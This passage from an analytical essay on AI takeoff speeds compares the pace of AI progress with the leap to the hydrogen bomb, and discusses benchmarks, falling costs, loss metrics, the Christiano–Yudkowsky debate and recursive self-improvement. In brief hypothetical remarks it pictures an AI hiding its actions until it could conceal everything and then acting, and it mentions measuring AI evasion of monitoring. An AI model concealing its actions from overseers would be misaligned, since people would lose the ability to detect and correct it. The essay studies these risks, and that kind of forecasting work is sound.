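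*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), also by a pseudonymous writer, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. The graph has too few points to show which fit is right.

### Why a pass-or-fail score can soar

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen more sharply than any of these trends. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An agent passes a project only if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

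The score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, but the underlying ability may have improved much less. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one bad mistake at any step makes a client reject the work. An agent must then get 96.4 per cent of steps right to pass 2.5 per cent of projects, and 99.1 per cent right to pass 41.3 per cent. Its failure rate per step falls from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent, an improvement of about fourfold. With 1,000 steps per project, both failure rates would be about a tenth as large, but the improvement would still be about fourfold.

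The same arithmetic applies to the gap between models. In Anthropic's table, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21 per cent of projects. Fable 5.2 passed nearly twice as many, which in this simplified picture requires only 43 per cent fewer mistakes per step.

This calculation shows that smooth improvement could have produced the recorded scores, but not that it did. Real mistakes are not independent, and agents can correct some of them. The sixteenfold rise matters more to clients, because they pay for finished projects, but the fourfold fall in errors is probably a better measure of how fast AI itself is improving.

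### Cost

The cost of AI has fallen fast, with no clear break in the trend. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, which would be a thousandfold in about two years and eight months. It took seven years to get from the Hiroshima bomb to a hydrogen bomb with close to a thousand times its yield, so steady progress in AI can be faster than a famous leap in weapons.

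Costs have fallen even faster on some tests. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, equivalent to more than 80-fold a year.

These figures describe only the falling price of abilities that AI already has. Users often choose a more powerful model instead of saving the money. But the falling price matters for a takeoff, because a company that could afford one system of a given ability could run a thousand of them for the same money less than three years later.

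### Can one design change multiply efficiency?

The hydrogen bomb was a new kind of device, so its closest counterpart in AI would be a new design that achieved much more with the same computing power. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model to the same level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

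In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find where this gain came from. They removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more computing power each model then needed. Together, the improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Others, whose effects they estimated from published research, added less than another factor of ten, so the total was under 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

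The researchers then trained models of different sizes and found that most of the gains did not grow with scale. The main exception was the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and its advantage over the LSTM grows as developers use more computing power. If the advantage grew as the fifth root of computing power, for instance, a thousand times as much computing power would make it about four times as large.

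Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the largest training runs of 2023 and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, within about a factor of three of the earlier estimate. The change from LSTMs to transformers supplied most of this gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text was the only other change whose benefit grew with scale, and together the two made up 91 per cent of the total.

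A single design change can greatly increase AI's efficiency, but the transformer's advantage was modest at the scale of experiments that anyone could afford in 2017. It grew as companies spent more on training. Fusion, by contrast, multiplied the record explosive yield by 46 in its first full-scale test. A new AI design could therefore matter as much as the hydrogen bomb's did without causing a visible jump in the year it was invented.

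The result depends on a long extrapolation, because nobody has trained an LSTM with as much computing power as a leading modern model uses. It also covers only the period up to 2023, before reasoning models. Still, it suggests that tests on small models could miss the next great design, because its advantage might barely show at that scale.

### Why AI has no kiloton

The yield of every bomb can be measured in the same unit because yield is an amount of energy. A two-kiloton bomb releases twice as much energy as a one-kiloton bomb. In late 2026 the two leading American AI companies argued publicly over whether a similar unit could work for AI.

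In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wanted companies to compare their models this way and use the results in shared safety standards. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then test it on a separate sample and record the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. The average of −ln(probability) is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and e raised to the loss is its perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

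The measure is useful because it has no pass mark that could exaggerate small gains, and because researchers can forecast it. Ramapuram and Krajewski (2025) note that scaling laws, the formulas developers use to plan large training runs, have traditionally predicted log-perplexity. OpenAI's leaders endorsed the proposal a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where a first limit should be set.

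*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 takes perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. A reader could not tell from those two numbers alone that one belongs to an early chatbot and the other to a system that can do original mathematics.

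Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss depends only on pretraining, not on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives scores from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

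| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, meaning it predicted text best, but it scored well below the reasoning models o1 and o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost equal loss. Someone tracking only loss would have missed the acceleration in 2024.

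In 2026 the disagreement between the measures reversed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. By November, OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. But neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in February, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Techkoll puts the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

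METR researchers suggest that test scores also depend on how well a model uses the text it writes while working on an answer. They hypothesize that OpenAI's gains came mainly from that skill in 2024 and 2025 and from pretraining in 2026, in which case the combined score could follow a straight line while loss turned sharply downwards.

The break in loss may have an ordinary cause. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and that its president described one model of early 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once a company solves such a problem, it can apply all its delayed improvements together. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anthropic's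 loss kept falling during those years, and its acceleration in 2026 is less clear. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The post doubts this but does not rule it out.

Kaplan had further objections to using loss as a limit. Developers could change their measured loss by adjusting the mix of training text or the format of the test. A cap might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Companies measure loss on different text, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the values. He proposed tracking several measures together instead, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

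Several measures together are more informative than loss alone, but they lack a common unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the size or speed of AI progress need a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Tests can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better.

A bomb's yield in kilotons is an indirect measure of destruction, but analysts could use the two-thirds rule to convert it into destroyed area. Researchers have no similar rule for predicting what an AI system will be able to do from a fall in loss or a ten-point gain on an index.

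## Does AI have anything like the gap between chemical and nuclear energy?

Researchers know of no gap in AI like the one between chemical and nuclear energy. The best candidate is the difference between today's systems and the human brain, which achieves general intelligence with modest resources. But nobody knows how large that difference is, or whether developers would close it in one step or many.

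### A millionfold gap with nothing in it

Chemical fuels and explosives release energy when the outer electrons of their atoms rearrange. Nuclear reactions change the nucleus, where far stronger forces hold the particles together. Burning one carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts (a unit for the energy of single particles), while splitting one uranium atom releases about 200 million. A uranium atom weighs about 20 times as much as a carbon atom, so if every atom splits, a kilogram of uranium releases about 2.5 million times as much energy as burning a kilogram of carbon. An ordinary reactor splits less than 1 per cent of its natural uranium, so it gets only about 20,000 times as much energy per kilogram as burning coal does.

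Physicists knew the approximate size of the gap decades before they could make use of it. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much. By 1920 the masses of atoms gave a separate estimate:

1. Four hydrogen atoms weigh about 0.7 per cent more than the helium atom they could form.
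2. By Einstein's formula, E = mc², the 0.007 kilograms lost from each kilogram of hydrogen would become 0.007 × (3 × 10⁸)², or about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules.
3. Burning a kilogram of carbon releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules, so the hydrogen would release about 20 million times as much.

The idea soon reached the general public. In 1931, seven years before Hahn discovered fission, Winston Churchill published a passage describing nuclear energy as "at least one million times more powerful" than the energy in coal (reprinted by Today in Science History).

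None of these calculations showed how to release the energy, or whether anyone ever would. In 1933 Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Physicists could therefore have predicted how large a nuclear leap would be, but not when it would happen.

Grace stressed that there is no energy source between chemical and nuclear, and saw no obvious counterpart to this gap in AI. Christiano agreed about the energy gap in 2018. He called the case for a nuclear leap much stronger than the case for a leap in any other technology, and said that equally strong arguments would do much to persuade him of a fast AI takeoff. A comparable gap in AI would require two ways of turning computing power into ability, one vastly more productive than the other, with no way to build anything in between.

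### Two premises behind gradual progress

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano bases his case for gradual progress on the premises that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and nearly as useful.

He also argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that would still transform the world. The earlier company would have made enormous profits in the meantime.

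The atomic bomb breaks this pattern because no worse version was easier to build. Christiano points out that accepting a weaker or less reliable nuclear weapon does not make it cheaper, and he concludes that no strong prediction about nuclear weapons followed from his theory. The exception rests on physics that scientists had worked out before anyone built a bomb, so it is not just a convenient excuse.

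AI could break the pattern if a single missing idea separated a powerful system from one that hardly works. Language models do not fit that description, since companies sell them in many sizes, and the smaller ones cost less and perform somewhat worse. AI could also break the pattern if a slightly worse system were nearly worthless. That is more plausible, because an agent that makes a few more mistakes can fail almost every long project, as the Remote Labor Index shows. But such an agent can still do shorter jobs, so it keeps much of its value.

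### Chimpanzees and humans

Human evolution is the strongest evidence that a slightly worse mind can be nearly useless. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolutionary terms, and a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet only humans have built anything like cities and nuclear reactors. Christiano himself called this the best argument for a fast takeoff.

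Yudkowsky argued for the comparison in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an online debate about *Takeoff speeds*. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10 per cent of humanity's impact on the environment. Natural selection adds only a limited number of genes in a few million years. It favoured human ancestors who were good at tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the same kind of brain could later design a nuclear power station. He concluded that a fairly small change to a mind can give it abilities in a huge range of new fields.

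Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to grow more steadily. He thought a system at the chimpanzee's stage, but built for usefulness, would look nothing like a chimpanzee and would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018.

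Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had found a difference between the two cases but no reason to expect smooth progress in AI. He argued that a small change with enormous effects was available to evolution, whatever it was selecting for, and that AI developers might also find one before their less general systems had time to transform the economy.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Much depends on whether developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. If they overlook one for years, its discovery could cause a leap. A reply to Ngo's question *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* defended Christiano by arguing that what a process selects for matters more than how well it selects. On this view, even if developers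 were as clumsy as evolution, progress would be gradual as long as they judged their systems by usefulness. Ngo's own analysis moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Christiano's answer makes the comparison much less useful as a forecast, but it does not rule out what Yudkowsky describes. The timing of human progress weakens the comparison further. Our species is about 300,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so the leap in impact depended on people accumulating knowledge and passing it on, as well as on the brain. Yudkowsky is right that 10,000 years is a very short time for evolution, but language models already learn from humanity's written knowledge, so AI may have gained part of the human advantage before reaching human-level intelligence.

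### Prototypes and crowded fields

Yudkowsky accepts that every breakthrough has precursors but doubts that they matter much. He noted that a pile that could almost sustain a reaction came only about an hour before the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in 1942. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but these did not fly at a fifth of its speed. A year before Bitcoin, no one released a cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

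He also argued that the outside world can turn smooth progress in ability into sudden changes in behaviour or results. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if regulators then take years to approve it. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to wait, but might act at once when it could hide everything.

Christiano draws a different lesson from the first aircraft. He argues that the Wright brothers' machine had to improve greatly before it was important, a point he, Ngo and colleagues later discussed. He thinks this is closely related to why so few people were working on aircraft, and that flying became more like an industry as the machines improved. The reactor also fits his view, since it produced only half a watt on its first run, partly because its operators held the power down, and the first atomic bomb took another two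 and a half years and an enormous industrial effort.

The two also disagree about where breakthroughs happen. Christiano attributes AlphaGo's sudden success to a large company entering a field in which individual programmers had set the records. He expected AI to attract so much investment that such easy gains would disappear. Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from neglected parts of large fields. The Wright brothers, for example, worked outside the main business of transport, and the first reactor was a tiny part of military research. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as Christiano expected, but most of that money goes to one family of methods. Heavy spending makes an overlooked improvement to language models less likely, but it is weaker evidence against a breakthrough in methods that few people are trying.

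Christiano wanted forecasts that could settle their disagreement. He argued that if strange prototypes can suddenly transform the world, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear from nowhere too. Yudkowsky did not expect many, because he thought regulation and slow adoption would hold them back. They discussed a bet on Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano guessed that its value would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two.

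Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 would have given about $160 million in 2025. Late that year Anthropic announced that one rival product, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano's guess was therefore much too low, but coding assistants did pass through many stages of partial usefulness, as he had predicted. Yudkowsky had allowed for almost any outcome, so this one is little evidence for his view. In a separate conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

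A history of small innovations still cannot rule out a large one. In a follow-up discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, considered a method that could match human scientific reasoning without much computing power. He observed that whether such a method exists is "just a fact about the physical world". Past inventions may help people guess how likely somebody is to find it, but they don't affect whether it exists.

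### A successor to language models

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that such a method does exist. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain, eventually will. His evidence is the brain itself. One brain design, without modification, invented farming, computers and rockets, and its blueprint fits in a fairly small genome. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have not yet discovered. His estimates describe a leap even sharper than the one Aschenbrenner expects:

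- Training a human-level system would take about one gaming graphics card, and less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.
- Once the new approach seemed relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence would take somewhere between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, implies millions of person-years for the same progress.
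- This stage would last two years at most, and could pass within a single training run.
- The new approach will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, though Byrnes has little confidence in this range.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom arrive long after they become possible. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Physicists could not have produced a chain reaction much earlier because they did not understand the nucleus. He suggests that, likewise, only a gap in knowledge may be holding back the next kind of AI. He expects language models to help researchers find that kind of AI, but only as search engines and other ordinary tools do.

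Byrnes also challenges Christiano directly by arguing that progress will stay gradual only if something slows it down after the new systems become impressive but before they become superintelligent. He cannot think of anything that would, since developers could quickly make a human-level system larger and faster, and run many copies of it.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that inefficiency would slow the takeoff. The first versions of a new approach might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take time. He expects that more than a year before a superintelligence could run on a gaming card, somebody would use a huge data centre to train a cruder system that could already automate much of AI research. Developers might also combine the new approach with language models, which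 would make the transition more gradual.

Greenblatt doubts that a simple core would make development quick. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet researchers needed many years to develop them. He also questions Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which passed human level soon after reaching it. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects future AI to progress more slowly. Near the level of top experts, he expects each tenfold increase in computing power to move a system about 1.2 standard deviations along the range of human ability. At that rate, covering the distance he describes in Go, about 5.5 standard deviations, would require nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

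These numbers are rough, but the objection is strong. Byrnes gives a good reason to think that a more efficient method exists, but his forecast also depends on its early versions being useless until just before they become superintelligent, and he gives a much weaker reason to expect that. Another reader of *Foom and Doom 1* doubted that the method was close, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding it. Someone replied that a training run with as much computation as a human lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, now costs only about $200,000. So many more groups can afford to look for it.

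The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that a new approach may come soon but doubts that it would cause a leap. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) he starts from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its simplest form, if *a* years have passed since the last great advance, the chance of another within the next *t* years is:

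t ÷ (a + t)

Nine years after the transformer, this rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives the same chance within about five years. The rule isn't based on anything specific to AI, so these estimates are only starting points.

Alexander expects companies to keep improving language models as long as more computing power produces better results. If progress stalls, he expects them to try the alternatives they already have, and the one that works to continue from roughly the same level at the same rate. His argument shows that a new approach need not cause a long delay more convincingly than it rules out a leap. The transformer's advantage appeared gradually because spending rose over several years. But as he notes, companies already have the computing power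 to train very large models, so they could run a new design at full scale almost at once.

### What the Sun showed in 1889

An online parable about "uncontrollable super-powerful explosives" sets this dispute in the late nineteenth century. A "catastrophist" expects a wholly new kind of explosive because the Sun evidently has a source of power far beyond gunpowder or dynamite. A "gradualist" replies that explosives have always improved step by step. The Sun stands for human intelligence and ordinary explosives for present AI. The parable's author wanted readers to judge the arguments by what people knew at the time, rather than by the outcome readers now know.

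Neither character has a decisive case on that test. In *Stellar Evolution and Its Relations to Geological Time* (1889), the Scottish geologist James Croll wrote that there were "two, and only two, conceivable sources" of the Sun's energy, gravity and the collision of bodies moving through space. Both answers were wrong, but he had noticed that gravity could have kept the Sun shining for only some tens of millions of years, while geologists thought the Earth was older. A careful reader could have concluded that physicists were missing something, but not that it would ever power a bomb.

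Readers of the parable objected that its choice of technology depends on hindsight, since a catastrophist might have made equally confident predictions about personal jetpacks or routine trips to Mars. Another pointed out that the Sun releases energy very slowly for its mass, at about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, compared with about one watt per kilogram for a person at rest. The Sun's total output is enormous because it has so much mass, so its existence did not show that anyone could release nuclear energy in an instant.

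These objections also limit the argument that physical evidence could have revealed the nuclear leap when past trends could not. The argument is right about 1903, when Rutherford and Soddy could use measurements of radioactivity to estimate the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. It is much less convincing about 1889, when scientists knew only that the Sun had a great source of energy they couldn't explain. The human brain similarly proves that general intelligence is possible, but the question for AI is whether anyone can now estimate the size of the gap.

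### Measuring the gap in AI

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but researchers disagree widely about how much computation it performs. In a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith used his main method to estimate that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough to match it. A person of 30 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain's total by that age is 10²² to 10²⁶ operations. Byrnes cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for training GPT-4, which is 2,000 times the low estimate for the brain and a fifth of the high one. On this measure, scientists cannot be sure that the brain learns more efficiently than GPT-4 did.

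The gap looks much clearer for language. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion fragments of text, roughly 150,000 times as many. But the child also learns from sight, touch and experiment, and starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The model also learns far more facts than any child. The comparison suggests that language can be learned much more efficiently than these models learn it, but the true advantage could be very different from 150,000-fold.

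Physics sets a firmer limit on the energy computing requires. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A leading AI chip of 2022, Nvidia's H100, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or more than 200 million times as much. One operation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller. If each operation erases a thousand bits, chips could still become more than 200,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit.

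The gap between the energy today's chips use per operation and the physical limit is comparable in size to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. But engineers have been narrowing it for decades by making each generation of chips somewhat more efficient than the last, whereas chemists could not gradually improve TNT until it released nuclear energy. A large distance between present technology and a physical limit is therefore weak evidence for a leap unless something also rules out the steps in between. The limit also applies only to the energy used by each operation, not to the number of operations intelligence needs.

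A new design that gains more than the transformer from each increase in computing power would be better evidence. Researchers could look for this in a series of small experiments before anyone built a large system, much as Rutherford and Soddy could estimate nuclear energy from tiny amounts of radioactive material. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published curves showing how transformers and LSTMs improve with scale. Byrnes cites the difference between them as proof that some designs gain more from computing power than others, but he has no such curve for the successor to the transformer that he expects.

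## Could AI that does AI research produce a jump as large as the hydrogen bomb's?

AI that does AI research could produce a leap as large as the hydrogen bomb's if it made research about ten times as fast and kept up that pace for a year. By late 2026, the best estimate was that it had made research twice as fast at one company, though that estimate was very uncertain.

AI systems already write code and run experiments to help develop their successors, whereas an atomic bomb could not help physicists invent the hydrogen bomb. The leap Aschenbrenner predicts depends on AI helping to build better AI, not on the comparison with the bombs.

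### A hundred million researchers

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates how much research labour AI could supply in 2027. He measures it in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

1. Companies would have tens of millions of chips, counted in units of an older Nvidia chip, each costing about $1 an hour.
2. At 2024 prices for one of OpenAI's models, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
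3. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, a trillion tokens an hour matches the thinking of nearly 170 million people. He rounds this to 200 million.
4. Keeping half of the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of 100 million researchers working day and night.

When Aschenbrenner wrote, a leading company had a few hundred researchers. He expects AI researchers to work at 10 to 100 times human speed before long, and he estimates that total research effort will increase about a millionfold.

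He expects progress to be only ten times as fast, not a million times. AI methods had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so ten years of progress in one year would be five orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.

If a millionfold increase in effort makes progress ten times as fast, the pace grows as the sixth root of effort. By the same relation, an increase 100 times smaller would still make progress about 4.6 times as fast, so the number of researchers matters less than it seems. The tenfold figure matters much more. Aschenbrenner calls it conservative, but it is a judgement, not a calculated result.

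If AI methods made ten years of progress in one year, they would be nine years ahead of their trend, by the measure AI Impacts uses for other technologies. The first full-scale hydrogen device was roughly 7 to 19 years ahead of the trend in nuclear yields, so the two leaps would be similar in size.

This leap could also look sudden to the public even if the research behind it had advanced steadily. The largest training runs take months, so Aschenbrenner suggests that companies might carry out only one or two during the year, each combining many improvements already tested on small models. The Mike test similarly followed years of theoretical work.

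### What could slow the research down

Aschenbrenner thinks the most important obstacle is computing power for experiments, because automated researchers would have no more of it than human researchers do. He argues that they would use it at least ten times as efficiently. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding mistakes and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models. He estimates that by then a company could train 100,000 models of GPT-4's size in a year.

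Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling objection. Universities employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, yet perhaps a thousand people inside companies produce most of the progress in leading systems. If more researchers would speed up progress so much, academics should be contributing more, and Bradbury thinks they aren't because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were not working on language models, and that those who were lacked the companies' private knowledge. He adds that, according to rumour, Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI and still had not pulled far ahead. Either explanation fits the small contribution of universities, so their example does not settle whether adding researchers would greatly speed up progress.

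Later evidence is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. This suggests that even clever researchers cannot easily do without experiments. But an attempt to measure how far researchers can replace computing power was inconclusive.

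Small experiments may also be a poor substitute for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues traced past gains and found that most came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods stop helping once they outgrow the computing power available to train models. In that case, AI researchers could make important discoveries that had little effect until somebody built more data centres.

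Another obstacle is the work that AI cannot yet do. If AI did 90 per cent of research instantly and people still did the other 10 per cent at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires nearly complete automation. Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning and expects the last tasks to delay the leap by a couple of years. In his slower timetable, AI speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, then speeds up progress by at least 3 times in 2027 or 2028 and at least 10 times in 2028 or 2029.

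Cunningham and colleagues show that a similar limit could apply to what AI researchers improve. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where computers can check results easily, so some parts of research could advance quickly while others limit overall progress.

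Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easiest ideas. Aschenbrenner agrees, but calls it a "knife-edge assumption" that a millionfold increase in effort would be only just enough to maintain the old pace of progress. In his rough calculation, methods improved about 100-fold in four years while a leading company's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. If tenfold more effort produces AI that is 100 times as efficient, and that AI supplies 100 times as much research effort, progress more than sustains itself. Even if he is wrong about this, he argues, the millionfold increase would bring a very large one-off gain before progress slowed.

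His calculation counts only people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, or nearly 120-fold in four years. If computing power for experiments grew that fast, the 100-fold improvement needed a roughly 100-fold increase in one of its main inputs. Progress would then be close to the threshold for sustaining itself. This objection is weaker against the argument about a one-off gain, which does not require progress to sustain itself.

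### From Turing's pile to Fermi's reactor

The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction also rests on the idea that progress might sustain itself. Alan Turing made an early version of it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He noted that a neutron's effect dies away in a small atomic pile but keeps growing in a large enough one. He suggested that most human minds are "sub-critical", because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds produce more than one. He asked whether a machine could also produce more than one. Turing was describing ideas within one mind, whereas Good's 1965 argument was about machines that design better machines.

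Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In the reactor that Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and the radiation doubled about every two minutes. With an average of 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky concluded that a tiny difference in feedback can separate a process that fades from one that grows without outside help. He also warned against judging the speed of a self-improving AI by the speed of the research that led to it, because physicists worked for years to build a reactor that then changed within minutes.

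A simple series shows why a feedback of one matters. Suppose an improvement of size 1 makes AI better at research, which leads to a second improvement, and so on. The feedback is the size of each improvement divided by the size of the one before.

| Feedback | First four improvements | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
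| 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

When feedback is below one, each improvement is smaller than the last and the total approaches a limit, whereas feedback above one makes each improvement larger than the last. The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 look similar at first, with totals of 3.4 and 4.6 after four rounds, so it may not be possible to tell from early results which process is under way. A large leap is also possible without a chain reaction, because feedback of 0.9 eventually multiplies the original improvement by ten.

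The comparison is imperfect because neutrons do not get harder to produce as a reaction proceeds, while discoveries usually do. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this difference in a mathematical model. Its "reproduction number" divides the gain in research productivity from each improvement by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above one, improvements build on each other and progress accelerates. As easy discoveries run out, the number can fall below one and end the acceleration, unless a new approach makes more easy discoveries possible.

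In Burtsev's model, more money and researchers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. So rapid progress doesn't prove that AI is improving itself in a chain reaction, and a chain reaction could begin before anyone noticed faster progress.

The speed of a chain reaction also depends on the delay between generations. In Fermi's reactor the average delay was about a tenth of a second, but a company needs months to turn research into a new model. By Burtsev's formula, if the reproduction number is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, the extra gain cannot double faster than about every ten months, however much the company spends. A leap within a year would therefore need much shorter cycles. Aschenbrenner suggests that a company could give up one of its five orders of magnitude to finish a training run in days instead of months.

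Burtsev also shows that an industry can cross the threshold even if no single company does. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements 0.6 times as large at the same company and 0.5 times as large at its rival, which copies or builds on it. Neither company could sustain a chain reaction alone, but their combined feedback is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

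### Estimating the feedback

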